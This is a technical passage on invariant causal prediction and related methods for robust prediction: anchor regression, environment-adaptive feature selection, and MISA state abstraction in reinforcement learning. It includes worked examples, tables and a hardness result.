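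They also analysed measurements of signalling molecules in cells, with the proteins P38 and Erk as targets. Using their simpler test, they identified Jnk, PKC and Akt as causes. When they hid Jnk, PKC and Akt together failed that test but passed the one that allows for confounding, with a p-value of 0.55. This result would be expected if Jnk is a common cause of PKC and P38, but one passing set in one data set is weak evidence.

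### Tests that reject the true causes

A test can also reject the direct causes even when nothing is wrong with the environments. Suppose Y = X1² + e, with X1 spread evenly from 0 to 1 in one environment and from 2 to 3 in the other. The relation is the same in both, but the least-squares line has a slope of 1 in the first and 5 in the second, so a linear test rejects {X1}.

Flexible tests, which are meant to solve this problem, can have problems of their own. Patel compared five of them on simulated data with ten features, 2,000 cases and five environments. At a nominal level of 5%, each test should have rejected the set of direct causes in about 5% of runs. The table gives the actual rates for three types of equation for Y: linear, nonlinear but always rising or falling without limit, and levelling off. The last column shows how often each test correctly rejected a set containing the direct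 causes plus a descendant.

| Test | Linear | Unlimited | Levelling off | Causes plus a descendant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple model, cases grouped by predicted value | 0.493 | 0.500 | 0.240 | 0.81 |
| Generalised covariance measure | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.973 | 1.00 |
| Richer model, no grouping | 0.060 | 0.020 | 0.160 | 0.86 |
| Richer model, cases grouped by features | 0.067 | 0.060 | 0.087 | 0.28 |
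| The same, with a further adjustment in each group | 0.040 | 0.060 | 0.080 | 0.16 |

Each false rejection rate comes from 150 runs, so a test with a true rate of 5% could easily come out at 2% or 8%. The differences among the last three tests are mostly small relative to this sampling error, but the first two tests are clearly unusable here.

Strong interventions cause this problem by moving the environments into different regions of the feature space. Any fitted model's errors vary from region to region. If each environment occupies its own region, the errors also differ between environments, and the test falsely detects a change in how Y responds to its causes. Grouping cases by predicted value doesn't solve this, because cases with quite different features can have the same prediction.

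The generalised covariance measure has a related problem. It predicts both Y and the environment label from the features, then checks whether the two sets of prediction errors are correlated. When the features almost determine the environment, predicting the label becomes nearly degenerate, and its errors do not shrink as the method requires. Patel reduced the false rejection rate from 1.000 to 0.133 by weakening a penalty in the regression, which is still well above 0.05.

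Patel chose the fourth test, which groups cases with similar features and compares environments only within each group. Its drawback is the low rate in the last column, which ICP can tolerate, as the previous section explained. Falsely rejecting the direct causes is worse, because ICP's guarantee depends on accepting them. In Patel's simulation with 1,000 features and 1,000 cases, the intersection of the accepted sets contained 0.38 non-causes on average, because the test sometimes rejected the direct causes and accepted other sets.

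The environments must differ enough for the test to reject the wrong sets, but their features must still overlap enough for a fair comparison. A rough way to check overlap is to predict the environment from the features. If the prediction is almost perfect, there is little overlap, and a flexible test may reject invariant sets. Method I avoids this problem when the equations are linear and the noise is normal, because its false rejection rate is then correct however far apart the environments are. The tests also lost their calibration when Patel tried to build a benchmark from real data.

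## Building a predictor from the selected features

ICP returns a list of features and a confidence interval for each weight, but a predictor needs one weight per feature. The usual next step is to regress Y on the selected features, using data from all environments. Even if the selection is correct, these weights contain sampling error, and if ICP has missed a cause, the regression cannot fully make up for it.

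### The error that remains after selection

In the running example, ICP selects X1. With 1,000 cases, the slope from regressing Y on X1 has a variance of 1/(1,000 × 2.5) = 0.0004, so it is typically off by 0.02. Under do(X1 = 100), this error adds 0.0004 × 100² = 4 to the squared error on average, the same amount that a chance weight on N adds under do(N = 100).

If ICP wrongly selects no features, the predictor is a constant, but Y still rises by 100 under do(X1 = 100), so the squared error rises by 10,000. The table compares four predictors. The first three rows ignore the small error in the intercept, and the last uses the pooled weights for unlimited data.

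| Features used | Ordinary data | do(X1 = 100) | do(Z = 100) | do(N = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.5 | 10,001 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| X1, 1,000 cases | 1.001 | 5 | 1.001 | 1.001 |
| X1 and N, 1,000 cases | 1.002 | 5 | 1.002 | 5 |
| X1 and Z | 0.975 | 76 | 99 | 0.975 |

Leaving out a cause is therefore as dangerous as keeping a non-cause, and which mistake does more harm depends on which variable people intervene on. If they only set Z, the constant predictor does better than the pooled fit once |Z| exceeds about 16. If they might set X1, the constant predictor is by far the worst choice.

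Omitting one cause also distorts the weights on the others. Take the earlier model B = A + k, Y = A + B + e, where A, k and e have variance 1, and suppose ICP selects only B. Regressing Y on B gives a weight of 1.5, because B partly stands in for A. Under do(B = 100), the prediction rises by 150 but Y rises by only 100, which adds 2,500 to the squared error. A weight of 1, B's true direct effect, would remove that error. But do(A = 100) raises B by 100 and Y by 200, so a weight of 1 would add 10,000 to the squared error, compared with 2,500 for the regression weight, and no single weight on B removes the added error under both interventions.

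### Rules for choosing an accepted set

An analyst could build the predictor from the intersection of the accepted sets, from the smallest accepted set, or, following Rojas-Carulla and colleagues, from the accepted set with the lowest error on held-out cases from the training environments. The table applies these rules to four versions of the running example, assuming perfect tests and unlimited data. The squared error in the training environments is in parentheses.

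| What changes between environments | Intersection | Smallest set | Lowest validation error |
|---|---|---|---|
| X1 and g | X1 (1) | X1 (1) | X1 (1) |
| X1 only | X1 (1) | X1 (1) | X1 and Z (0.5) |
| g only | None (2) | None (2) | X1 (1) |
| Nothing | None (2) | None (2) | X1 and Z (0.5) |

The last row illustrates why Rojas-Carulla and colleagues say that ICP predicts very badly when all the environments are identical. ICP then uses no features, while their rule uses every feature that helps. They acknowledge that ICP has a different purpose, finding causes. Their rule also does better in the third row, where it finds X1 and ICP finds nothing.

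The second row shows the disadvantage of the validation rule, which keeps Z because nothing in the training data disturbed Z's relation to Y. The intervention do(Z = 10) then raises the error from 0.5 to above 26. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues saw the same pattern in 100 simulated data sets, where their rule usually dropped the non-causal features that the training environments had disturbed and usually kept the undisturbed ones.

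They also describe which non-causal features can remain after selection. With perfect tests and no exact cancellations, the smallest of the best-predicting invariant sets contains every direct cause of Y. Any other feature in that set is either a direct effect of Y or another direct cause of such an effect, like the suppressor D, which was part of the noise in Z.

ICP's coverage guarantee no longer holds under the validation rule. The only remaining guarantee is the worst-case theorem for invariant sets, which depends on an untestable assumption about the new environment.

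With limited data, the selected set can also include irrelevant features. {X1} and {X1, N} predict almost equally well, so the choice between them depends on chance. By an approximate calculation, {X1, N} has the lower validation error in about a third of samples when 40% of the cases are used for fitting and 60% for validation, the split used in the simulations by Rojas-Carulla and colleagues.

The validation rule is also more sensitive to weak tests. In small samples, Method II often fails to reject {X1, Z}. This does not harm ICP's selection, but the validation rule will often choose {X1, Z} because its pooled fit has a slightly lower error than the fit to X1 alone.

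Lowering the significance level makes the tests accept more sets, which shrinks the intersection but gives the validation rule more sets to choose from. At a level of zero, the validation rule becomes pooled least squares on all the features.

Under Patel's conditions and with perfect tests, the smallest accepted set equals the intersection of all accepted sets. The two rules differ when the accepted sets don't overlap. In the earlier example with A, B and C, the smallest accepted set is {C}, which is correct, but the intersection is empty. The test rejects the empty set here, so the features ICP selects need not form an invariant set.

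A small invariant set may include variables that aren't direct causes of Y. Suppose A influences Y only through two direct causes, and the environments disturb only A. Then {A} and the pair of direct causes are both invariant, and {A} is smaller. A predictor based on A fails when someone sets one of the direct causes.

For cautious uses, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues suggest reporting the predictions from all the accepted sets. If some set remains invariant in the new environment, its prediction is among those reported with probability at least 1 − α. In the second row of the table, for a case with X1 = 0 and Z = 10, {X1} predicts 0 and {X1, Z} predicts 5. From this gap, the analyst can see that the answer depends on whether Z still follows Y.

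### Which stable relations to use

Validation error measures performance in the training environments, so it can be a poor guide to the worst case. Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2023) offer an alternative in *Which Invariance Should We Transfer?* They call a feature mutable if its equation changes between environments and stable otherwise. They predict Y from the stable features as if someone had set the mutable ones by hand. Their predictor can use effects of Y whose equations never change. In the running example, all three features are mutable, and the prediction is X1.

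Liu and colleagues prove that using every stable feature minimizes the worst-case error if Y does not directly influence anything downstream of its mutable direct effects. If it does, using fewer stable features can be better.

A small example shows how this happens. Let Y be 1 in three-quarters of cases and 0 in the rest. M is a mutable effect of Y, and Q is a stable effect of both Y and M. When M = 0, Q is always 0. When M = 1, Q is 1 in two-thirds of the cases with Y = 1 and in none of those with Y = 0. If someone had set M by hand, the best predictions would be

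- 3/4 when M = 0,
- 1 when M = 1 and Q = 1,
- 1/2 when M = 1 and Q = 0.

Suppose M always equals Y in a new environment. These predictions have a mean squared error of 0.203, while always predicting 3/4 gives 0.188. The predictor lowers its estimate to 1/2 when M = 1 and Q = 0, although Y is always 1 when M = 1 in this environment.

To find the best subset of stable features, Liu and colleagues estimate a causal graph. For each subset, they train a neural network to set the mutable features, based on their causes, to maximize the prediction error. They choose the subset with the lowest maximum error.

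The method was tested on patients' scores for everyday functioning, which measure the severity of Alzheimer's disease. The features included brain-region volumes and genetic information, and the environments were seven age groups, four for training and three for testing. Grouping equivalent feature subsets reduced the search from more than 33 million subsets to 25,307 groups. The table gives the largest squared error in any test group.

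| Method | Largest error |
|---|---|
| Stable subset with the lowest estimated worst case | 0.890 |
| Stable subset with the lowest validation error | 1.069 |
| Anchor regression | 1.138 |
| Accepted set with the lowest validation error | 1.165 |
| ICP | 1.176 |
| Ordinary prediction from all features | 1.399 |

Subsets with lower validation errors tended to have higher worst-case errors, which supports the argument against choosing a subset by validation error. But Liu and colleagues repeated the split only three times, and one age group had just 27 cases, so the small differences in the middle of the table mean little.

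### Anchor regression

Anchor regression, introduced by Rothenhäusler and colleagues, is designed for interventions of limited size and lets the analyst choose how large a shift to protect against. An anchor is an outside variable that influences the system but is not influenced by it, such as an environment label. For separate environments, Londschien (2026), in *CVaR anchor regression protects against rare shifts*, writes the quantity to minimize as

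average residual variance + γ × average squared mean residual,

where both averages run over the environments, weighted by their share of the data.

At γ = 1, the sum is the ordinary mean squared error, so anchor regression is the same as least squares. At γ = 0, anchor regression ignores differences between the environments' means. As γ increases, it puts more emphasis on making the mean residual zero in every environment. *Causal Robustness from Synthetic Environments* (2026) adds the condition that some set of weights makes all these means zero. If several sets do, the limit as γ grows is the one with the smallest residual variance.

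In the running example, anchor regression with environment labels gives the pooled fit, with its weight of 0.099 on Z, for every value of γ. This is because all the means are zero, so the penalty is zero for any weights. The method responds to shifts in means, not to changes in variances or in g.

For a case where it does help, let g be 1 and X1 have variance 1 in both environments, and let

Z = Y + h + s,

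where the shift s is 1 in one environment and −1 in the other. The mean residual is then −wZ in one and wZ in the other. The quantity to minimize is

(1 − w1 − wZ)² + (1 − wZ)² + wZ² + γwZ²,

which gives

wZ = 1/(2 + γ), w1 = (1 + γ)/(2 + γ).

If a new environment shifts Z by c, the squared error is (1 − wZ)² + (1 + c²)wZ². The table gives this error for several values of γ.

| γ | Weights on X1 and Z | c = 0 | c = 1 | c = 2 | c = 3 | c = 10 |
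|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1.50 | 2.75 | 25.5 |
| 1 | 0.67, 0.33 | 0.56 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 1.56 | 11.7 |
| 4 | 0.83, 0.17 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.97 | 3.5 |
| 9 | 0.91, 0.09 | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.91 | 1.7 |
| Unlimited | 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

For a shift of size c, the best choice is γ = c². Rothenhäusler and colleagues prove more generally that, for linear models, the quantity anchor regression minimizes equals the worst mean squared error over shifts up to √γ times as large as those in training, in the same directions. With γ = 4, the error is 0.72 instead of 0.50 when nothing shifts Z, but it stays at or below 0.83 for shifts of up to 2.

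This does not protect against arbitrary hard interventions, because any finite γ leaves some weight on Z. With γ = 4, do(Z = 100) still adds about 278 to the squared error.

Bühlmann suggests choosing γ based on the size of shift the analyst expects, or by holding out whole environments and checking the worst error on them. If the variables are jointly normal, γ can also correspond to a quantile. For example, using γ = 3.84 minimizes the 95% quantile of the expected squared error given the anchor. Small environments limit the effect of a large γ because the penalty also includes the noise in their average residuals. Londschien finds that when environments are equal in size, the effective γ cannot exceed the number of cases in each.

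Anchor regression also allows environments to affect Y or hidden variables directly, which ICP does not. The causal weights may then predict poorly. Take the earlier model X1 = H + k, Y = X1 + H + e, with H hidden and all three noise variances equal to 1. If a new environment shifts H by t, a predictor with the causal weight of 1 on X1 has an expected squared error of 2 + t². With a weight of 2, the residual is e − k, and the expected squared error is 2 for any t. If the training environments shift H, anchor regression approaches this weight as γ grows.

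A single γ can be too conservative when large shifts are rare. In an example by Londschien, nine-tenths of the data come from environments that shift one feature by 1 in either direction, and the rest come from environments that shift another by 3. The average squared shift is 0.9 for both features. Protecting against the shift of 3 requires γ = 10, which also protects against shifts of 3 in the first feature, even though that feature never shifts by more than 1 in the training data.

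Londschien therefore averages the squared mean residual over only the worst share α of the data, rather than all of it. With α = 0.1, γ = 1 is enough to cover the rare shifts. Londschien also tested the method on New York taxi fares, treating pickup zones as environments. The training data came from July 2019 and the test data from April 2020, during the pandemic. Lowering α and γ together reduced the error in the worst tenth of zones and kept the average error about the same.

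### Choosing features for each environment

All the predictors so far use the same weights in every new environment. Zuo and Wang (2026), in *Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection*, instead decide in each environment which features to use, including unstable ones. Their method, EACS, has three steps:

1. Fit one predictor for each candidate set of features, using the pooled training data.
2. Measure each predictor's error in each training environment.
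3. Train a selector to choose the set with the lowest error, using only a summary of the features, such as their means, standard deviations and correlations.

In a new environment, the selector needs a batch of cases but not their values of Y.

In the running example, X1 and Z are positively correlated in Environment 1 and negatively correlated in Environment 2, so a selector could distinguish the two environments. It would use the pooled fit to X1 and Z in Environment 1, with an error of 0.836, and X1 alone in Environment 2, with an error of 1. The average error would be 0.918, compared with 0.975 for the pooled fit in both environments. If the weights themselves could vary between environments, the errors would be 0.5 and 0.8, with an average of 0.65.

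Zuo and Wang are mainly interested in missing causes. In their example,

Y = C1 + C2 + e, X = C1 − C2 + u,

where C1 is hidden and all four terms on the right have variance 1. On undisturbed data, C2 alone has an error of 2, while C2 and X together have an error of 1.5, because X carries information about C1. If a new environment adds noise of variance v to X, the second error becomes 1.5 + 0.25v, so dropping X is better once v exceeds 2. The selector can detect this from the larger variance of X.

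However, noise of variance v in C1 has exactly the same effect on the distribution of C2 and X as noise of variance v in X. Keeping X still gives an error of 1.5 + 0.25v, but dropping it now gives 2 + v. With v = 10, keeping X gives an error of 4 in both cases, while dropping it gives 2 if the noise is in X and 12 if it is in C1. A selector that uses only the features therefore cannot make the right choice in both cases.

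Zuo and Wang tested EACS on hourly bike rentals in Washington, D.C., using four weather features and treating each of 730 days as an environment. They trained on four-fifths of the days and tested on the rest, in five rotations. ICP selected no features in any rotation, so it predicted a constant. Cross-validation chose γ = 1 for anchor regression each time, which made it equivalent to least squares apart from minor fitting details.

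| Method | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| Weights that vary with the summary | 30.37 |
| EACS | 33.78 |
| Least squares | 35.08 |
| Anchor regression | 35.10 |
| ICP | 47.44 |

EACS reduced the error of least squares by about 4%, but letting every weight vary with the summary reduced it by 13%. In predicting income in different states from census data, the two adaptive methods had errors of 0.6140 and 0.6134, compared with 0.6165 for least squares. These differences are small relative to the variation between groups of test states.

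Varying only the choice of features can be safer than varying the weights. In simulations, EACS did better than varying the weights when there were at least five irrelevant features, or when shifts in training were much weaker than in testing. In the census data, a version with varying weights and a fixed summary had an error of 24.11 in Alaska, whose summary was far outside the training range. The corresponding version of EACS had an error of 0.89 there, and least squares had an error of 0.78.

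EACS can learn to drop an unstable feature only if some training environment has disrupted that feature's relation to Y. It also cannot assess a single case on its own. If someone sets Z by hand for one case in an otherwise ordinary batch, the summary will barely change and the selector may still use Z.

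## The reinforcement-learning experiment with three state variables

ICP looks for the direct causes of one target. A program that plans must predict results many steps ahead, so it also needs the causes of those causes. Zhang and colleagues extended ICP to find them and tested this on a model with three variables. They concluded that any nonzero weight on the third variable "will lead to arbitrarily large generalization error". The claim is correct, but their papers don't explain why least squares gave that variable any weight.

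### Why return has more causes than reward

A Markov decision process is the standard model of a reinforcement-learning task. At each step, a program observes a state, takes an action and receives a numerical reward. The next state depends only on the current state, the action and chance. The return is the sum of all rewards from now on, with each reward multiplied by a discount factor β, between 0 and 1, for every step of delay. The value of a state is the expected return from that state.

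Zhang and colleagues give the example of CartPole, a task in which a program balances a pole on a moving cart. The cart's position and the pole's angle are enough to predict the reward, but predicting the return also requires their velocities, which determine the later positions and angles.

Variables that have no effect on the current reward can matter most for predicting return. Suppose the reward is x2, and the new x1 and x2 each equal the previous x1 plus noise. If the noise has mean zero, the expected current and future rewards are x2, x1, x1 and so on, so the value with discount factor β is x2 + x1β/(1 − β). With β = 0.9, this is x2 + 9x1. A predictor of return must therefore include all the reward's ancestors, meaning its direct causes, their direct causes, and so on.

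Zhang and colleagues study block MDPs, families of environments that share everything relevant to the reward and differ only in the rest. For a robot that washes dishes, for example, the kitchen wallpaper may change from one environment to another. They want to find a model-irrelevance state abstraction, which is a rule that tells the program what to ignore. The rule may treat two observations as the same only if they give the same reward and the same probabilities for what comes next, once the ignored details are left out.

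Keeping only the reward's ancestors provably gives a valid rule in every environment, as long as the environments differ only through interventions on other variables. Every cause of an ancestor is also an ancestor, so the ancestors' next values depend only on their current values, the action, and noise that no environment changes.

### Linear MISA

Their method for finding the ancestors is linear MISA, where MISA stands for model-irrelevance state abstraction. It uses a store of past steps, each labelled with its environment:

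1. Run ICP with the reward as the target and the current state variables as the features.
2. For each variable that ICP selects, run ICP again with that variable's next value as the target.
3. Repeat this for any new variables until there are none, and keep every variable selected along the way.

With n state variables, each run uses a significance level of α/n. This keeps the chance of selecting any non-ancestor of the reward to at most α, provided ICP's assumptions hold in the runs on the reward and its true ancestors. The first mistaken selection must come from one of those runs. If there is any non-ancestor to select, at most n − 1 variables are ancestors, so there are at most n such runs, and their error probabilities add up to at most α. With three variables and α = 5%, each run uses about 1.7%.

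The published pseudocode contains an error. It adds the selected variables to the result and then skips any variable already in the result, so a program that followed it literally would stop after the run on the reward and, in CartPole, miss both velocities. The accompanying text makes the intended procedure clear, and skipping only the variables that have already had their own run fixes the error.

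Linear MISA handles only linear relationships, and the number of variable sets it must test doubles with each extra variable. Zhang and colleagues note that a nonlinear version of ICP could replace the linear one, but it would still need a list of variables to choose from, which images do not provide.

Time order makes this problem easier than the running example, where Z is an effect of the target. Here the features describe the current state and the target comes afterwards, so no feature can be an effect of the target. In a thesis that retells this work, *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (2022), Lyle compares a program whose data show rain beginning before people open their umbrellas with one that has only a snapshot of rain and umbrellas. Time order does not remove every ambiguity, and both accounts also assume that, given the current state, the new values of different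 variables are independent. That assumption would fail if a single coin flip set two variables at once.

### The experiment

In all versions of the experiment, Zhang and colleagues trained on three environments with soft interventions on the noise variables. Linear MISA selected x1 and x2. They then fitted one linear predictor to those two variables and another to all three, and tested both in new environments that set x3 to various values. The two-variable predictor had zero generalization error, while the three-variable predictor's error grew with the value of x3.

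Zhang and colleagues gave one set of equations for this experiment in a 2020 workshop paper and another in the conference paper later that year, and Lyle's thesis has a third. The last column of the table gives the correlation between x2 and x3 after ten steps for each set, assuming that every variable starts at zero and every noise term has variance 1.

| Version | New x1 | New x2 | New x3 | Correlation of x2 and x3 |
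|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workshop | x1 + ε1 | x1 + ε2 | x3 + ε3 | 0 |
| Conference | x1 + ε1 | x1 + ε2 | x2 + ε3 | 0.8 |
| Thesis | x1 + ε1 | x2 + ε2 | x2 + ε3 | 0.9 |

In the thesis version, x2 and x3 have the previous x2 as a common parent. After nine steps, that parent has a variance of 9, and x2 and x3 each add separate noise of variance 1. Their covariance is therefore 9 and each has a variance of 10, which gives the correlation of 0.9. The correlation keeps rising during the episode.

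Both 2020 papers describe x3 as "uncorrelated" in the caption quoted in the first section. This is accurate for the workshop equations, under which x3 is independent of x1 and x2, but not for the conference equations. Lyle's caption also keeps the word "uncorrelated". Perhaps the wording stayed the same when the equations changed. In all three versions, x3 is irrelevant to predicting either the reward or the return.

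The papers omit the sample size, the noise variances and the method used to fit the predictors. Lyle adds that the reward is a linear function of x1 and x2, and that the figure plots the Bellman error. This error is the gap between the predicted value of a state and the reward plus β times the predicted value of the next state.

The Bellman error can greatly understate how wrong the predicted values are. Suppose the predictor gives x3 a weight of w, and an environment holds x3 at a. Every state's predicted value is then off by wa. The Bellman error compares a state's predicted value with the reward plus β times the next state's predicted value, where β is the discount factor. Both predictions are off by wa, so the gap is only (1 − β)wa. If β = 0.99, as in another of the paper's experiments, with w = 0.02 and a = 100, each predicted value is off by 2 but the gap is 0.02. The Bellman error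 still grows without limit as a increases, so the claim about arbitrarily large errors holds for either measure.

### Where the weight on x3 came from

The claim applies only if x3 has a nonzero weight, and it is not obvious why it would. If the reward is a noiseless linear function of x1 and x2, least squares gives x3 a weight of zero. Four steps of data would normally determine the three weights and the intercept exactly. Floating-point rounding would leave a weight of roughly 10⁻¹⁵, far too small to visibly raise the error unless x3 were enormous.

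The fitting method may have shrunk the weights or stopped early. In the earlier example, which had the same correlation of 0.9, early stopping left a weight of 0.184 on x3. By that point, a predictor without x3 would have converged almost completely. This would explain why the reported error was practically zero without x3 but grew when x3 was included.

Another possibility is that the target was noisy. The experiment is in the conference paper's Section 7.1, "Model Learning", and a model of the environment has to predict the next state, which includes noise. Even if the reward has no noise, the return does, because it depends on noise in later steps. A regression for the next x2, fitted to 1,000 independent cases from the tenth step of the thesis version, would typically give x3 a weight of about 0.023 by chance. Setting x3 to 100 would then add about 5 to the squared error on average. With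 a noisy target, however, the predictor without x3 could not have an error of exactly zero, unless "generalization error" means the increase over the training error or an average that removes the noise.

The soft interventions could also have created a nonzero weight on x3 that would remain however much data was collected. Suppose one of three equally large environments adds 1 to the mean of ε2, while all the noise variances stay at 1. In the thesis version, x2 − x3 equals the latest ε2 minus the latest ε3, so a high value makes it more likely that the data come from that environment, where the next x2 will also tend to be higher. If the previous x2 has a variance of 9 and the same distribution everywhere, pooled least squares predicts the next x2 with a weight of about −0.094 on x3. Setting x3 to 100 would then add about 89 to the squared error. This does not happen if the interventions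 change only the variances. The papers do not specify whether the interventions changed the means or only the variances.

If the environments differ only in their noise variances, x3's ideal weight is zero in every environment, so an analyst could drop x3 using data from just one, for example with a significance test on its weight. Zhang and colleagues compare linear MISA only with a predictor that uses every variable, so the experiment shows that removing x3 helps, but not that removing it requires comparing environments.

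### Interventions on the target's own noise

ICP assumes that no environment changes the equation for the target. The run with the reward as the target satisfies this assumption because the interventions change only the state variables. When the noise in x1 and x2 differs between environments, any set that lacks x1 or x2 fails the invariance test. The sets {x1, x2} and {x1, x2, x3} both pass, so ICP selects the variables they share, x1 and x2. If the reward has no noise, though, the standard tests divide zero by zero, and the p-value depends on rounding errors or on how the software handles the division.

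The run on the next value of x2 is different because one of the interventions changes ε2, the noise term in the equation for x2. If the variance of ε2 rises from 1 to 4 in one environment, every feature set fails the invariance test with enough data, as in the running example when the noise in Y changed. Selecting no features in this run keeps the final answer as x1 and x2, but Li and Goeman's convention of selecting every feature would add x3 again.

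The reported selection was correct, but x1 and x2 are both direct causes of the reward, so the run on the reward is enough to explain it. The experiment therefore does not test the repeated runs that linear MISA adds to ICP. Under the conference equations, a reward that depended only on x2 would have tested them, because the method would have had to find x2 from the reward and then x1 from x2.

When x2 is the target, an analyst could leave out the environment that changes ε2, as Peters and colleagues left out yeast strains that lacked the target gene. This works in the conference version, because interventions on ε1 still disturb x2's cause, x1. But in the thesis version, x2 depends only on its own past, so ε2 disturbs the cause at one step and the target at the next. Without the environment that changes ε2, x2 has the same distribution in every remaining environment, so the empty set passes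 and ICP selects nothing.

Changing only the starting value of x2 avoids this problem. Lyle objects that such an intervention gives the variable the desired value for only one step. That is a serious limitation when a variable soon returns to its usual range, but less so here, because x2 carries its starting value forward through the whole episode.

The training interventions also conflict with a rule in the appendix to the 2020 papers. Zhang and colleagues allow interventions only on variables that are not ancestors of the reward, since otherwise the environments no longer share the same relevant dynamics. The experiment intervenes on the noise of both ancestors. Zhang and colleagues add that ICP will still find the correct variables in this situation. That is true for the run on the reward, but ICP's guarantee does not cover runs where the interventions change the target's equation.

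Following the rule would create a different problem, because the proof that linear MISA can find all the ancestors relies on Theorem 2 of Peters and colleagues, which requires interventions on every feature, including the ancestors. If the environments disturb only x3, the reward has the same distribution in all of them, and ICP selects no features.

Lyle deals with the conflict by separating two stages. The training environments may include interventions on ancestors, which help identify the right variables. The program then learns the value function from environments that satisfy the block MDP assumption, and the test environments include interventions only on other variables. The separation matters because interventions on ancestors can change the value function. In the thesis version with β = 0.9 and a weight of 1 on x2 in the reward, adding 1 to the mean of ε2 raises the value of every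 state by 90. Changing only the variance of ε2 leaves the values unchanged, because both the reward and the equations are linear.

Lyle also suggests intervening on every non-ancestor and selecting the largest invariant set instead of the intersection. The set {x1, x2, x3} predicts the reward equally well in every environment, so a test on the reward alone would keep x3. The suggestion works only if invariance also requires the set to predict its own next values in the same way in every environment. This excludes x3 because the interventions change the equation for x3.

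No procedure can identify whether a variable is an ancestor if it never varies in training. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a non-ancestor that has the same constant value in every training environment. A rule that keeps this variable looks valid in training but can fail when a new environment makes it vary.

### The nonlinear experiments

For images, Zhang and colleagues replaced the search over subsets with an encoder, a neural network that compresses each image into a short list of numbers. Other networks predict the reward and the next image from these numbers and a separate representation of whatever is specific to one environment. A classifier is trained to predict the environment from the encoder's numbers, and the encoder is trained to make that prediction as hard as possible.

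This condition differs from ICP's, which allows the features to have any distribution in each environment. In the three-variable experiment, the interventions change how much x1 varies, so x1 gives some information about the environment. The classifier would therefore push the encoder to discard x1, even though it is a true cause. The condition makes more sense if interventions stay outside the reward's ancestors, as the appendix requires, although the program's behaviour can still lead it to different states in different environments.

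They also prove a bound on the error of a learned model in a new environment. If the model's error in training is at most δ, the error in the new environment is at most

δ + 2LW,

where L limits how quickly the next state can change with the current one, and W is the distance between the two environments' distributions of encoded states. An encoder that ignores x3 keeps W unchanged when someone sets x3. If the encoder passes x3 through, W grows with the size of the intervention and the bound becomes useless. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the conditions for the theorem are hard to guarantee in practice.

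Three experiments used simulated robots, with ten random seeds each. In one, the network learned to predict the movements of a running cheetah from images with two background colours, and was then tested on new colours. It had a lower error than the same method trained on one colour, a model trained on the pooled data without the classifier, and invariant risk minimization, the method of Arjovsky and colleagues. Zhang and colleagues found invariant risk minimization very hard to tune.

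In another experiment, the network learned to imitate an expert's actions from two camera angles and was tested on a third. Its test error rose during training, but more slowly than that of the single-environment and pooled versions. In the conference paper, Zhang and colleagues add that invariant risk minimization did better here after significant tuning. They suggest that the fixed data set may have helped it, since the data changed during training in the other experiments.

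In the last experiment, a program learned to swing a pole upright on a cart. Its observations included an extra number equal to a true state variable multiplied by 1 in one training environment, 2 in the other and 3 in the test. The true variable also had a little noise added, to encourage the program to rely on the extra number. The paper's method had a much smaller gap between training and test performance than invariant risk minimization or soft actor-critic, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm trained on both environments together.

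The extra number is closer to Z than to x3, because its relation to the true state changes between environments. The added noise probably was not the main cause of the failure. If the true variable has variance 1 and the noise has variance 0.01, pooled least squares would estimate the true variable with a weight of 0.91 on the noisy reading and 0.05 on the extra number. Multiplying by 3 in the test would then cause an error of about 7%. Soft actor-critic also failed when Zhang and colleagues left the noise out, so a method more flexible than linear regression may have relied on the extra number for other reasons.

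### Later work on the method

In the thesis, Lyle describes the results as a proof of concept that does not solve the general problem of generalizing to new environments. A remaining difficulty is that methods based on invariance compare fixed data sets, while a learning program's data changes because it visits different states as its behaviour improves.

*Model-Invariant State Abstractions for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2021) also builds on ICP, but proposes a separate abstraction for each variable. Linear MISA combines the results of all its runs into one set, so a model fitted to that set uses both x1 and x2 to predict the next value of either, although in the thesis version each needs only its own past. Keeping separate sets leaves fewer unnecessary weights to estimate. For example, with 20 variables that each depend on two others, a linear model would need 40 weights instead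 of 400.

Mutti and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance Discovery for Systematic Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, study a more ambitious problem, in which a program interacts with some environments and must then plan for any task in a whole class of environments. They prove that, under specific assumptions about the causal structure, the amount of data required grows only polynomially, but their guarantee includes an error term that no amount of data removes.

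## Selecting features when there are too many subsets to test

Each extra feature doubles the number of subsets that ICP has to test, so 20 features have about a million. In *Efficient Identification of Direct Causal Parents via Invariance and Minimum Error Testing*, Nguyen and Sabuncu (2024) timed a Python version of ICP on 1,000 cases. It took about 3 seconds with 12 features and half an hour with 21. At that rate, 40 features would take about 30 years.

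Faster methods exist, but they need extra assumptions or lose ICP's coverage guarantee. Some remove unstable features such as Z but keep irrelevant ones such as N.

### Why no fast method always works

Gu and colleagues asked whether a better algorithm could avoid testing every subset. They considered two environments and assumed that the analyst knows all the variances and covariances exactly, so limited data is not an obstacle. The task is to decide whether any set of features has least-squares weights that are the same in both environments and not all zero.

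They prove that this problem is NP-hard. If an algorithm could always solve it in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grew no faster than a fixed power of the number of features, then every problem whose solutions are quick to check would also have a polynomial-time algorithm. Most computer scientists believe that some of those problems have no such algorithm, but nobody has proved it.

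The proof translates a logic puzzle called 3SAT into a regression problem. A 3SAT puzzle is a list of clauses, each naming three true-or-false variables and a value for each. A solution assigns values to the variables so that at least one variable in every clause has the value listed there. Three variables have eight combinations of values, and seven of them satisfy a given clause. For each clause, Gu and colleagues create one feature for each of these seven combinations. They then add a single extra feature, so k clauses give 7k + 1 features. In the first environment, every feature in any set gets a weight of 1. They choose the covariances in the second environment so that the weights are again all 1 only if the set contains the extra feature and exactly one combination per clause, and no two combinations give the same variable different values. Each invariant set therefore corresponds to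 one solution of the puzzle.

The problem stays hard even when at most one such set exists, so the difficulty does not come from having many to choose from. It also stays hard if the features are uncorrelated in one environment, or if each is correlated with only a few others. Approximating the predictions of an invariant set is hard too. With d features, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a squared distance from those predictions below 1/(20d), relative to the size of Y, unless the general belief is wrong. Ordinary sparse regression is easier to approximate, because fast methods such as the lasso give reasonable predictions even when they select the wrong features.

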